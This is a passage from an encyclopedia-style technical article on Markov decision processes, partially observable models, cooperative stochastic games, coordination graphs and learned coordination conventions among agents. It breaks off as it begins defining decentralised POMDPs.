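# Cooperative stochastic games and decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes

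## Markov decision processes, hidden states and games: the background

A cooperative stochastic game is a mathematical model of several decision makers, called agents, who act at the same time in a shared, changing environment and all receive the same reward. For example, when two robots carry a table across a room, each chooses its own movement, but the table's path depends on both movements, and the robots succeed or fail together. If each robot has only its own camera and cannot know what the other sees, the situation can be modelled as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which each agent acts only on its own observations.

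Both models combine two older bodies of theory. Operations researchers developed the Markov decision process in the 1950s to describe one agent making a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. During the same period, game theorists were working out how several agents with separate interests would act.

### One agent that sees the state

In a Markov decision process (MDP) an agent observes the state of its world, acts, collects a reward and lands in a new state that depends partly on chance. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define the model by its states, actions, transitions and rewards, and add a discount factor for problems without a fixed end:

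- $S$, a finite set of states $s$;
- $A$, a finite set of actions $a$;
- $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- $R(s,a)$, the expected immediate reward for taking $a$ in $s$;
- $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The Markov assumption is that the next state and the expected reward depend only on the present state and action, so an agent that knows the present state gains nothing from also knowing the earlier states and actions.

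The agent tries to collect a large total reward over time, which is usually calculated in one of two ways. With a finite horizon $h$, the total is the sum of the rewards over exactly $h$ steps. With an infinite horizon, a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, to keep the sum finite. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted sum in a process that stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. A discount factor of 0.9 therefore suits a task that lasts ten steps on average.

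A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Under a finite horizon the best rule usually changes as the end approaches, since an agent on its last step has no future to protect. Under an infinite discounted horizon there is always a best policy that is stationary, meaning that it maps each state to one action regardless of the time. It also needs no randomness. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total from taking action $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards. The Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the optimal values together:

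$$V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a),\qquad Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s').$$

In words, the best total reward from a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted best total from the next state, for the action that makes this sum largest. An agent that knows $V^*$ can act optimally by looking one step ahead.

Value iteration solves the equation by repeated substitution. It starts with a guess of zero for every state, puts the guess into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new guess, and repeats until the values settle. After $k$ sweeps, the values are exactly the optimal values for a horizon of $k$ steps. Each sweep shrinks the largest remaining error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so the process converges and the equation has only one solution.

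A small corridor shows the method at work. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, takes three cells in a row, L, M and R. A step left or right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering R pays 1 and ends the task, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Value iteration then produces these numbers:

| Sweep | $V(L)$ | $V(M)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.800 |
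| 2 | 0.576 | 0.944 |
| 3 | 0.783 | 0.970 |
| Limit | 0.857 | 0.976 |

The reward takes one extra sweep to reach L, because L is two steps from R. In the limit, the Q-value at M is 0.976 for moving right and 0.792 for moving left, so the optimal agent moves right.

In practice one stops the sweeps early. Kaelbling and colleagues report that if no state's value changed by more than $\varepsilon$ in the last sweep, acting greedily on the current values loses at most $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ against the optimum in any state. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is 0.18, a loose bound for a task whose values are below 1. The greedy policy is often optimal long before the values are accurate, and in the corridor it is optimal after the first sweep.

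### One agent that cannot see the state

Kaelbling and colleagues begin with a robot in an office building. Its sensors sometimes mistake a T-junction for a corner, so it never knows for certain where it is. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends a Markov decision process to such cases by adding a finite set of observations $o$ and an observation function $O(o\mid s',a)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent receives $o$ but never sees $s'$.

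Reacting to the latest observation alone works badly, since the robot would do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike. It needs memory, and the obvious memory is its whole history of actions and observations, which grows with every step. The belief state $b$ is a compact substitute: a probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything the agent has done and observed. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one, $b'$:

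$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\sum_s T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

The sum in the numerator gives the probability of each state after the action, and the factor in front of it weights that probability by how likely the observation is in that state. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose an object is equally likely to be in the left or right room, and a sensor identifies the correct room 85% of the time. After one "left" reading, the belief that the object is in the left room is 0.85. After a second "left" reading, it is $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2)$, or about 0.97. Garrido-Merchán uses this example to show that the agent can discard the readings and keep only the current probabilities.

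Movement changes beliefs too, even when the agent observes almost nothing. Kaelbling and colleagues describe four cells in a row, of which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent starts in one of those three with equal probability, and a step goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise. If it steps east and does not find the goal, its belief over the four cells becomes (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After a second step east without finding the goal, its belief is (0.10, 0.16, 0, 0.74). An agent that started in the second cell would probably have reached the goal, so not finding it is evidence that the agent started in the fourth cell and has been walking into the wall.

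The belief can replace the history because it contains everything about the past that is relevant to planning. The expected reward of an action now is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. The belief and the model give the probability of each next observation, and the update gives the next belief from $b$, $a$ and $o$. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore give the same expected future reward under any plan followed from then on. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The most likely state alone is not enough, because it leaves out how uncertain the agent is, and an agent unsure of its location may do better to read a sign than to walk on.

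A POMDP is therefore itself an MDP whose states are beliefs, a result that Garrido-Merchán traces to the control theorist Karl Johan Åström in 1965. This MDP has infinitely many states, because there are infinitely many probability distributions even over two rooms. The argument also requires the agent to know the action $a$, which is an input to the belief update. A lone agent always knows the action because it chose it, but agents with private observations generally do not know what their partners have just done.

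Over a finite horizon, a policy tree can also represent a plan without using beliefs. The top node holds the first action, and a branch for each possible observation leads to the next action, down to depth $h$. A tree of depth $h$ consists of a first action and, for every observation, any tree of depth $h-1$, so the number of possible trees grows quickly with depth. With three actions and two observations, there are 3 trees of depth one, 27 of depth two, 2,187 of depth three and more than 14 million of depth four.

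The geometry of the value function makes this problem easier. The expected reward of any one tree is a linear function of the belief, so the optimal value is the upper surface of a finite collection of lines or planes. That surface is convex, and it is highest towards the corners of the belief space, where the agent is nearly certain of the state. A planner can discard every tree that is nowhere on the surface, and Kaelbling and colleagues observe that this usually removes most trees.

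### Several agents that choose once

In a one-shot game each of $n$ agents picks one action, all at the same time, and every combination of actions gives each agent a payoff. A combination $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ is a joint action. The stag hunt is a standard example, here with Garrido-Merchán's payoffs, agent 1's number first:

| | Agent 2 hunts stag | Agent 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
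| **Agent 1 hunts hare** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against fixed policies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy, one policy per agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. In the stag hunt, both agents hunting stag is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to hare drops from 4 to 3. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to stag drops from 3 to 1, although both agents would prefer the first. Hare is the safer choice, and hunting stag gives an agent a higher expected reward only if it believes its partner will hunt stag with probability above two thirds.

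Some games have no equilibrium in fixed actions. In matching pennies, one agent wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so the loser could always have won by turning its own coin over. If each agent instead plays heads or tails with equal probability, neither can raise its expected payoff by changing its own policy. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium once agents may randomise. The proof maps each joint policy to the set of best responses to it and applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees a joint policy that is a best response to itself. Nash added that in two-person zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria give a player the same expected payoff, and that this need not hold in general. In the stag hunt, for example, different equilibria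 give a player different payoffs.

### Several agents in a changing world

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, combined games with changing states. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call the result the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's version was narrower than the modern one. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry, it had two players with opposed payoffs and a positive chance of ending at every step, which has the same effect as a discount factor.

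*Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (Bowling and Veloso, 2004) describes the general form of a stochastic game, also known as a Markov game. It consists of $n$ agents, a set of states $S$, an action set $A_i$ for each agent $i$, a transition function $T$ and a reward function $R_i$ for each agent. At every step, all agents see the state $s$ and simultaneously choose their actions, which form a joint action $a$ in the product set $A=A_1\times\dots\times A_n$. Agent $i$ then receives $R_i(s,a)$, and the next state follows the distribution $T(s'\mid s,a)$. The product set grows quickly with the number of agents. For example, five agents with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions.

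A stochastic game with one agent is an MDP, and one with a single state is a repeated game. A stochastic game is cooperative if all the agents have the same reward function.

When agents have separate rewards, the simple maximum in the Bellman equation no longer works. At each state the agents face a payoff table whose entries are immediate rewards plus discounted future values, and an agent may be unable to secure its largest entry. Garrido-Merchán gives a state with two actions per agent in which one joint action leads to payoffs of 9 for agent 1 and 0 for agent 2, while the other three lead to 0 and 9. Agent 2 can always avoid the joint action that gives agent 1 its 9, and agent 1 gets 0 in every equilibrium. A planner must therefore decide which solution of the table to carry back to earlier states, and with general rewards there is no single right choice.

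If all agents but one follow fixed stationary policies, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent MDP, whatever the rewards are. The others' behaviour becomes part of its transition probabilities and rewards, and an optimal policy for this MDP is a best response to their policies. This reduction fails when several agents learn at once, because each agent's environment then changes as the others change their policies.

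In planning and machine learning, "cooperative" means that the agents share one reward function, so there is nothing to divide and no agreement to enforce. Economists usually use "cooperative game" for a game in which players with separate payoffs can form coalitions and make binding agreements, and the main question is how to divide the gains. Both usages appear in the literature on stochastic games. Kohlberg and Neyman (2015), for example, define a "cooperative solution" for stochastic games in which each player has its own payoff.

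### Notation

Symbols vary between authors. Garrido-Merchán, for instance, writes $h_t$ for a history, where $h$ below is the horizon.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $n$ | number of agents, with $i$ for any one of them |
| $s$, $S$ | a state, the set of states |
| $a_i$, $A_i$ | an action of agent $i$, its set of actions |
| $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, $A$ | a joint action, the set of joint actions |
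| $T(s'\mid s,a)$ | probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under $a$ |
| $R(s,a)$ | shared reward, or $R_i(s,a)$ where each agent has its own |
| $o_i$, $o=(o_1,\dots,o_n)$ | agent $i$'s observation, the joint observation |
| $O(o\mid s',a)$ | probability of observing $o$ after $a$ has led to $s'$ |
| $\gamma$, $h$ | discount factor, horizon |
| $\pi_i$, $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$ | agent $i$'s policy, the joint policy |
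| $V$, $Q$ | value of a state, value of an action in a state |
| $b$ | belief state |

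## The cooperative stochastic game and its reduction to a single decision maker

The main difficulty in general stochastic games is that a planner has no single right way to solve each state's payoff table. A shared reward removes this difficulty because all the agents rank the joint policies in the same order. A best joint policy then exists in the ordinary sense, and a planner can find it by solving the single-agent Bellman equation. The number of joint actions is still a difficulty, as is the agents choosing their actions separately.

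### The model and its names

A cooperative stochastic game is a stochastic game $(n,S,A_1,\dots,A_n,T,R,\gamma)$ in which every agent receives the same reward $R(s,a)$ instead of a separate reward $R_i(s,a)$.

Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, use the same tuple for learning problems. Set beside the MDP, it differs only in who acts and in what counts as an action:

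| | MDP | Cooperative stochastic game |
|---|---|---|
| Decision makers | one | $n$, acting at the same time |
| States | $S$, seen by the agent | $S$, seen by every agent |
| Actions | one set $A$ | a set $A_i$ for each agent, with product $A$ |
| Transitions | $T(s'\mid s,a)$ for an action $a$ | $T(s'\mid s,a)$ for a joint action $a$ |
| Reward | $R(s,a)$ for an action $a$ | $R(s,a)$ for a joint action $a$, the same number for all |
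| Discount | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ |
| Policy | one map from states to actions | $n$ maps, $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ |

A cooperative stochastic game with one agent ($n=1$) is an MDP, and one with a single state is a repeated game with a common payoff. In that repeated game, the agents do best by always playing the joint action with the largest reward. If that reward is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, their discounted return is $1/(1-0.9)=10$. The stag hunt is not a common-payoff game, because its two agents can earn different amounts.

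Boutilier (1996), in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, proposed the model as a framework for cooperative planning and called it the multiagent Markov decision process (MMDP). Boutilier defined it as an MDP in which each agent performs one component of every action. It is also an $n$-person game in which the players share one utility function. Boutilier examined how far single-agent planning and learning methods carry over to several agents.

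The model has different names in different fields. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), AI researchers call it a multi-agent MDP, and control theorists and game theorists call it a Markov team or team Markov game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) traces "team Markov game" to a 2002 paper by Wang and Sandholm. *Best-Response Dynamics and Fictitious Play in Identical-Interest and Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) calls the model an "identical-interest stochastic game".

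*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also describes a looser variant in which each agent has its own reward function, which it may keep private, and the team tries to maximise the average reward. A planner that knows every reward function can set $R$ to their average, which gives an ordinary cooperative stochastic game. Agents that know only their own reward functions cannot do this, so they need to exchange information.

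### One controller for all the agents

Suppose a single controller sees the state and chooses every agent's action. Its problem is an MDP with states $S$, action set $A$, transitions $T$ and reward $R$, and its optimal value $V^*$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation with the maximum taken over joint actions. By the reduction theorem, separate agents can also achieve $V^*$ with deterministic policies.

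The proof has two halves. Whatever policies the agents follow, the controller could issue the same actions with the same probabilities. It would then pass through the same states and collect the same rewards, so no joint policy earns more than $V^*(s)$ from any state $s$. For the other half, an MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy $\pi^*$ that is stationary and deterministic. It assigns to each state a list of actions,

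$$\pi^*(s)=\big(\pi_1^*(s),\dots,\pi_n^*(s)\big),$$

and each entry depends on nothing but $s$. Agent $i$ observes $s$, so it can follow $\pi_i^*$ by itself. If every agent does this, together they choose $\pi^*(s)$ in every state and earn $V^*$.

The second half of the proof relies on $\pi^*$ being deterministic. A controller may also toss one coin and order either "both left" or "both right", but this randomised policy does not split into separate policies, because two agents that each toss their own coin end up mismatched half the time. The proof also needs every agent to see the whole state, since otherwise $\pi_i^*(s)$ would depend on information that agent $i$ lacks, and it needs all the agents to hold the same $\pi^*$. Garrido-Merchán warns that readers often overlook this last condition, and that although the reduction preserves the optimal value, it gives independent agents no way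 to agree on one of several optimal joint policies.

An example shows the calculation. Two robots stand beside a heavy box in state $A$, and each can push or wait. If both push, the box moves with probability 0.8, which pays 10 and ends the task. Otherwise they remain in $A$. If one robot pushes alone, the reward is $-1$, and if both wait it is 0. The discount factor is 0.9. Suppose pushing together is best. Then

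$$V^*(A)=0.8\times 10+0.2\times 0.9\times V^*(A),\qquad V^*(A)=\frac{8}{0.82}\approx 9.76.$$

This is ten times the value of the middle cell in the corridor example, because the controller faces the same chances for a reward ten times as large. To check the supposition, compute the Q-value of every joint action:

| | Robot 2 pushes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 pushes** | 9.76 | 7.78 |
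| **Robot 1 waits** | 7.78 | 8.78 |

If both robots wait for one step, the value is $0.9\times 9.76=8.78$, and if only one pushes, it is 1 lower, at 7.78. Pushing together has the highest value, 9.76, so 9.76 solves the Bellman equation. The optimal joint policy is for both robots to push, and it can be split into a separate instruction for each robot.

### Too many joint actions

The controller's action set grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions, so a Q-table for 1,000 states would hold nearly ten billion entries.

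Guestrin, Koller and Parr (2001), in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, avoid the list by using the fact that most agents interact directly with only a few others. They write the total Q-value as a sum of local terms that each depend on a few agents' actions. A coordination graph records the dependencies. It has one node per agent and an edge between any two agents whose actions appear in the same term. Their example has four agents arranged in a ring:

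$$Q=Q_1(a_1,a_2)+Q_2(a_2,a_4)+Q_3(a_1,a_3)+Q_4(a_3,a_4).$$

Only $Q_2$ and $Q_4$ involve agent 4, so agent 4 can work out its best action for every combination of $a_2$ and $a_3$ and store the resulting value in a table $e_4(a_2,a_3)$. The problem now has three agents. Agent 3 does the same for every combination of $a_1$ and $a_2$, which gives $e_3(a_1,a_2)$, and agent 2 then produces $e_2(a_1)$. Agent 1 picks the action with the largest entry in $e_2$ and announces it. Agent 2 looks up its best reply, followed by agent 3 and then agent 4. The resulting joint action maximises $Q$ exactly, and no agent ever lists the joint actions.

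On a ring of ten agents with five actions each, exact elimination checks 1,030 cases instead of 9,765,625. Eliminating an agent takes 125 cases, because each of its 5 actions is tried against the 25 combinations of its two neighbours' actions. Eight such steps leave two agents, which need 25 cases and then 5 more. The number of cases grows exponentially only in the induced width of the graph, which is the largest number of remaining neighbours that any agent has when it is eliminated. On a ring this is two. If every agent is linked to every other, the first of ten agents has nine neighbours, and the method needs at least as many cases as trying every joint action.

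So far this maximises a single step's total. For long-run rewards, Guestrin and colleagues describe the state by variables, such as the condition of each machine in a network, and approximate the value function by a weighted sum of small functions,

$$V(s)\approx\sum_j w_j\,h_j(s),$$

where each $h_j$ depends on only a few variables. Each variable's next value also depends on only a few variables and actions, so the expected future value of $h_j$ is again a local function. Added to the local rewards, it yields a new set of local Q-terms, and the agents can coordinate by elimination as before. An agent needs to observe only the variables that appear in its own term.

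A linear program finds the weights by minimising a weighted average of $V$, subject to the constraint that $V(s)$ is at least $R(s,a)$ plus the discounted expected next value, for every state and joint action. Any function that satisfies these constraints is at least $V^*$ in every state, so minimising the average brings $V$ closer to $V^*$. There are exponentially many constraints, but they all hold if the largest violation is at most zero, and the largest violation is the maximum of a sum of local functions. Elimination, over state variables as well as actions, can therefore also be used here to replace the constraints with a compact set of linear ones.

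Guestrin and colleagues tested the method on simulated computer networks in which one agent per machine decides whether to reboot it. A machine can be good, faulty or dead, and idle, loaded or finished with a process. A finished process earns a reward of 1, a reboot loses any running process, and a dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. Thirty machines have more than $10^{28}$ states and about a billion joint actions. Running time grew linearly with the number of machines for a fixed type of network. The policies had clearly higher estimated values than those from two earlier learning methods, in which agents share rewards or values with their neighbours. They also came close to an upper bound obtained by removing the harmful effects that machines have on one another.

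Much of the gain came from the value function. The method beat the two competing methods even with basis functions so simple that the agents did not need to coordinate while acting. Functions over pairs of neighbouring machines, which do require communication, improved it further. On a network built as a ring of rings, however, the pairwise version could not be solved because its induced width was too large. There is also no general guarantee on how close the weighted sum comes to the true value function. The results therefore support the method on sparse networks with a good choice of $h_j$, but provide little evidence about dense ones.

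Later work still uses the coordination graph but has found limits to it. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) proves that some cooperative problems, even single-step ones, have Q-values that no sum of pairwise terms can represent. For example, suppose three robots earn 1 if all three push and 0 otherwise. If we add up the rewards of the eight joint actions, with a minus sign wherever an odd number of robots waits, we get 1. Any sum of pairwise terms would give 0, because each term ignores one robot, and changing that robot's action flips the sign but leaves the term unchanged, so the contributions cancel.

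Exact maximisation is also NP-hard on general graphs with cycles, so no known method is fast in every case. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links every pair of agents, and exact elimination offers no advantage on such a graph. The paper instead simplifies the problem by assuming that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, so agents affect one another only through the reward.

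### Optimal policies and equilibria

Every optimal joint policy in a cooperative stochastic game is a Nash equilibrium. If one agent could raise its own expected reward by switching policy, it would raise everyone's, and the original joint policy would not have been optimal.

The converse is false. Suppose both robots always wait. A robot that pushes alone cannot move the box and loses 1 at each attempt, for a discounted total of $1/(1-0.9)=10$ if it never stops. Neither robot gains by changing its policy alone, so this joint policy is an equilibrium. Its value is 0, while the optimal value is 9.76.

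In an even worse equilibrium, each robot pushes with probability $q$ of about 0.094 at every step. Pushing and waiting then give a robot the same expected total, so it has no reason to change its policy. That total is about $-0.94$, less than the robots would get by doing nothing. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but this guarantee is weak in a cooperative game because the agents want the best joint policy, and an equilibrium may be far from it.

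The gap matters to planners because improving one agent at a time takes much less computation than searching all the joint actions. With ten agents and five actions each, a planner that revises the agents in turn makes 50 comparisons per state instead of nearly ten million. If it revises each agent's policy while holding the others fixed, it stops at a joint policy that no single agent can improve. Ding and colleagues prove that such a policy, called "agent-by-agent optimal", is the same as a Nash equilibrium. A planner that used this method starting from "both always wait" would stay there.

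Ding and colleagues ask how much the agents must know about one another's current actions to escape such poor equilibria. Their example has three agents in a line, with rewards for the pair 1 and 2 and for the pair 2 and 3. The total is 2 if all choose action 0 and 1.2 if all choose action 1, and both are equilibria. Suppose instead that agent 2 sees agent 1's action before choosing, agent 3 sees agent 2's, and each copies what it sees. Agent 1 then gains by switching from 1 to 0, because the others follow and the total rises to 2. Seeing actions does not always help, though. If agent 2 sees both neighbours and plays 0 unless both play 1, neither neighbour gains by switching alone, and the team remains at 1.2.

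Their theorem explains the difference. The agents decide in order, and each must see the actions of all earlier agents that the coordination graph links to it or to any later agent. Under this condition, a joint policy is globally optimal whenever no agent can improve its reply to any combination of actions it might see. The failed arrangement violates the condition because agents 1 and 3 decide before agent 2, and agent 3 does not see agent 1's action even though agent 1 is linked to agent 2. On a sparse graph, each agent needs to see the actions of only a few others, although finding the order that requires the least observation is itself a hard problem. If the policies are deterministic and all agents know them, the agents do not need to send messages, because each can compute the earlier actions from the state.

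### Several optimal plans

The robots with the box have one optimal joint action, and any agent that solves the controller's MDP knows its part in it. The trouble starts when there are ties. Boutilier (2013), in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, a companion paper that dates from 1996, uses a game in which two agents each move left or right and earn 1 if they end up in the same place:

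| | Agent 2 goes left | Agent 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 goes right** | 0 | 1 |

Both agents can compute that (left, left) and (right, right) are optimal, but if agent 1 follows the first plan and agent 2 follows the second, they earn 0. It is also an equilibrium for both agents to choose left or right with equal probability. Each action then earns 0.5 in expectation, so neither agent can do better by changing its policy alone, and the pair earns half of what it could.

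Boutilier calls this the coordination problem and describes where it occurs in a 1996 paper on multiagent decision processes. An action is potentially individually optimal for an agent in state $s$ if it belongs to at least one optimal joint action there. It is only "potentially" optimal because its value depends on what the other agents choose. In the table, both actions are potentially individually optimal for both agents. Agents can safely choose independently if each has only one such action, or if every combination of such actions is optimal. Otherwise, each agent can choose a potentially individually optimal action and the resulting joint action can still be suboptimal. Random choice is less likely to succeed as the number of agents grows. If five agents choose at random between two plans that require all of them to match, they succeed with probability 1/16.

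Ties can arise in any state of a long task, and an agent's choice now affects which states come later. Boutilier deals with this by splitting the task into one-shot state games, one for each state. In the state game at $s$, every agent receives $Q^*(s,a)$ for joint action $a$, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted optimal value of what follows. The table for the robots with the box is a state game. Because the entries of a state game include future rewards, the agents follow an optimal policy for the whole task if they choose a largest entry in each state they reach. They can therefore solve the coordination problem one state at a time.

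One way to settle it is to talk. Another is a convention, a rule that all agents know in advance, such as driving on the right. Boutilier's lexicographic convention needs only an order on the agents and an order on each agent's actions, both known to all. In each state, every agent does the following:

1. It computes the set of optimal joint actions, using the shared model.
2. It keeps those in which agent 1's action comes earliest in agent 1's order.
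3. Among those, it keeps the ones in which agent 2's action comes earliest, and so on through the agents until one joint action is left.
4. It performs its own part of that joint action.

With left before right, both agents arrive at (left, left).

To prove that the convention is optimal, start with a single state $s$. The set of optimal joint actions is finite and not empty, and all agents compute the same set because they use the same model. No two different joint actions tie in the ordering, so exactly one comes first. All agents therefore select the same joint action $\hat a(s)$, and because each performs its part, they carry out $\hat a(s)$. Since it is optimal,

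$$V^*(s)=R(s,\hat a(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,\hat a(s))\,V^*(s').$$

This equation holds in every state. It also defines the value of the policy "play $\hat a(s)$ in each state $s$", and it has only one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1. So the convention achieves $V^*$ from every state without the agents exchanging messages.

To choose among optimal joint actions, the agents must order whole joint actions. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and earn 1 if they move to opposite sides. The optimal joint actions are (left, right) and (right, left). If each robot took the earliest of its own potentially optimal actions, with left ordered before right, both would go left and block each other. The lexicographic rule compares robot 1's actions first, so it selects (left, right), and robot 2 goes right.

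The convention assumes that all agents have the same model, the same set of optimal joint actions and the same two orderings. A designer who builds the whole team can arrange this, but the assumption fails when agents from separate training runs meet for the first time. Researchers test this situation with robots and game-playing programs.

### Learning a convention from experience

If no designer has fixed a convention, agents that play the same state game repeatedly may learn one. Boutilier's simulations use fictitious play and a closely related Bayesian method. In fictitious play, an agent counts how often its partner has taken each action, treats the frequencies as the partner's probabilities, and plays a best response. If several actions are equally good, it picks one at random.

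In the left/right game, suppose both agents start with a count of one for each action. Neither has a preference, so each chooses at random. With probability one half they match, and from then on each expects the other to repeat its action and so repeats its own. Suppose instead that agent 1 goes left and agent 2 goes right. Agent 1's counts for its partner are now one left and two right, and agent 2's are two left and one right. Both switch, so they fail to match again. Every count is now two, and the agents choose at random again. They therefore get a new chance to coordinate every two rounds, and Boutilier gives the probability that they still have not coordinated as round $k$ begins as $1/2^{\lfloor k/2\rfloor}$, where the brackets round down. As the tenth round begins, this probability is 1 in 32.

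Larger groups did not learn more slowly. In simulations with $n$ agents and $n$ actions, averaged over 30 trials, ten agents were almost certain to coordinate by the fourth meeting. When many agents choose at random in the first round, one action usually has more users than any other, and everyone's best response is then to choose that action.

Uneven penalties slow learning. Suppose a match gives a reward of 4, (left, right) gives 1 and (right, left) gives 0. Agent 1 begins by going left, because left gives it a higher reward if they mismatch, and agent 2 begins by going right for the same reason. Neither is indifferent, so neither chooses at random. Agent 1 becomes indifferent only when it believes its partner goes right with probability $4/7$. With whole-number counts, this first happens at the sixth meeting and then at every seventh meeting after that. The chance of failure still falls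 exponentially, but it now takes seven rounds to fall as much as it did in one.

Agents often see only the outcome of their partners' actions, not what their partners tried to do. Boutilier models this with a version of the left/right game in which each agent ends up in the wrong place with probability 0.1. A matched pair of choices earns 0.82 on average and a mismatched pair 0.18. The Bayesian learners estimate their partner's action from the outcome, so they update their counts by fractions. After two misses the counts are about 1.94 and 2.06, and because they are not equal, the agents do not choose at random. They keep missing each other as long as every action has its intended effect. Across failure rates of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, with 1,000 trials each, agents coordinated more slowly when their actions were more reliable.

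Convergence improves slightly if agents also choose at random among nearly best actions. A cruder estimate of the partner's action works better in this game. Each agent credits its partner with 0.9 of the action that the outcome suggests and 0.1 of the other, whatever it believed before. The counts then return to exact ties after two misses, and agents learn about as fast as when they see each other's actions.

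These learners never stop reconsidering their choices, so a run of bad luck can disrupt a pair that has already coordinated. Boutilier therefore adds a rule for discarding joint actions. After each outcome, every agent compares how likely that outcome was under each optimal joint action and keeps only those with the highest likelihood. Suppose both agents end up on the left. The joint action (left, left) produces this outcome with probability 0.81 and (right, right) with probability 0.01, so both agents discard (right, right) and go left from then on, even if both had tried to go right and failed. Because the rule uses only information that every agent can see, all agents discard the same joint actions. If an agent also considered its own attempted action, it might discard a different joint action from its partner, leaving the two permanently mismatched.

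The rule sped up learning in both games that Boutilier tried. In a game with three actions, it guaranteed coordination after a single meeting, mainly because each outcome in that game identified a single plan. If two plans lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, the agents cannot tell them apart by observation and must keep learning. Boutilier rightly presented the experiments as suggestive rather than conclusive, since they cover small one-state games whose structure the agents already know.

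*Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) credits Monderer and Shapley with the proof that fictitious play converges to equilibrium in every one-shot game with identical interests, and *Best-Response Dynamics and Fictitious Play in Identical-Interest and Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* extends this result to identical-interest stochastic games. The equilibrium reached may be a poor one, like that of the two waiting robots. Agents that must also learn the rewards often settle on poor equilibria, as experiments with independent learners on the "climbing" and "penalty" games show.

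### The value of a state where coordination may fail

Splitting a task into state games assumes that the agents will coordinate in every state they reach. If they have not yet learned to, $V^*$ overstates the value of those states to them, and a policy computed from $V^*$ may lead them into a coordination problem they would do better to avoid.

Suppose two agents can enter the left/right game and play it for ever, or take a safe alternative worth 9.5 in total. With $\gamma=0.9$ the game is worth 10 to a pair that always matches, so the controller's MDP recommends entering. But let the agents have no convention, so that they choose at random until they first match and repeat that choice afterwards. Write $U$ for the value of the game before they have matched. Half the time they match at once and earn the full 10, and half the time they earn nothing and try again one step later:

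$$U=0.5\times 10+0.5\times 0.9\times U,\qquad U=\frac{5}{0.55}\approx 9.09.$$

They should take the safe alternative. If they had already matched in an earlier visit, they should enter.

A planner therefore needs to know how far coordination has progressed as well as the state of the world. Boutilier (1999), in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, adds the condition of the coordination mechanism, such as "matched" or "not yet matched", to each state and runs value iteration over the enlarged set. The resulting policy enters or avoids a coordination problem depending on whether the long-term benefit of having learned to coordinate outweighs the short-term losses from failed attempts.

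## Private observations: the decentralised partially observable model

Agents can divide a central controller's plan among themselves only if each of them sees the whole state, and in many teams they do not. Garrido-Merchán uses a small rescue problem to show how private information changes the theory. A victim is behind the left or the right door of a building, with equal probability. Two rescuers each receive a private signal that points to the correct door 80% of the time. They cannot talk, and each must enter one door. The team earns 10 if both enter the victim's door, loses 10 if both enter the other door, and receives a penalty $p < 0$ if they split up.

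### The model

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, extended the POMDP to several agents that each have their own view of the state. In the notation used so far, a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is a tuple

$$(n,\;S,\;A_1,\dots,A_n,\;T,\;R,\;\Omega_1,\dots,\Omega_n,\;O,\;h,\;b_0).$$

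The agents, states, actions, transitions and shared reward are those of the cooperative stochastic game, and $h$ is the horizon. The new parts are:

- $\Omega_i$, a finite set of observations for agent $i$;
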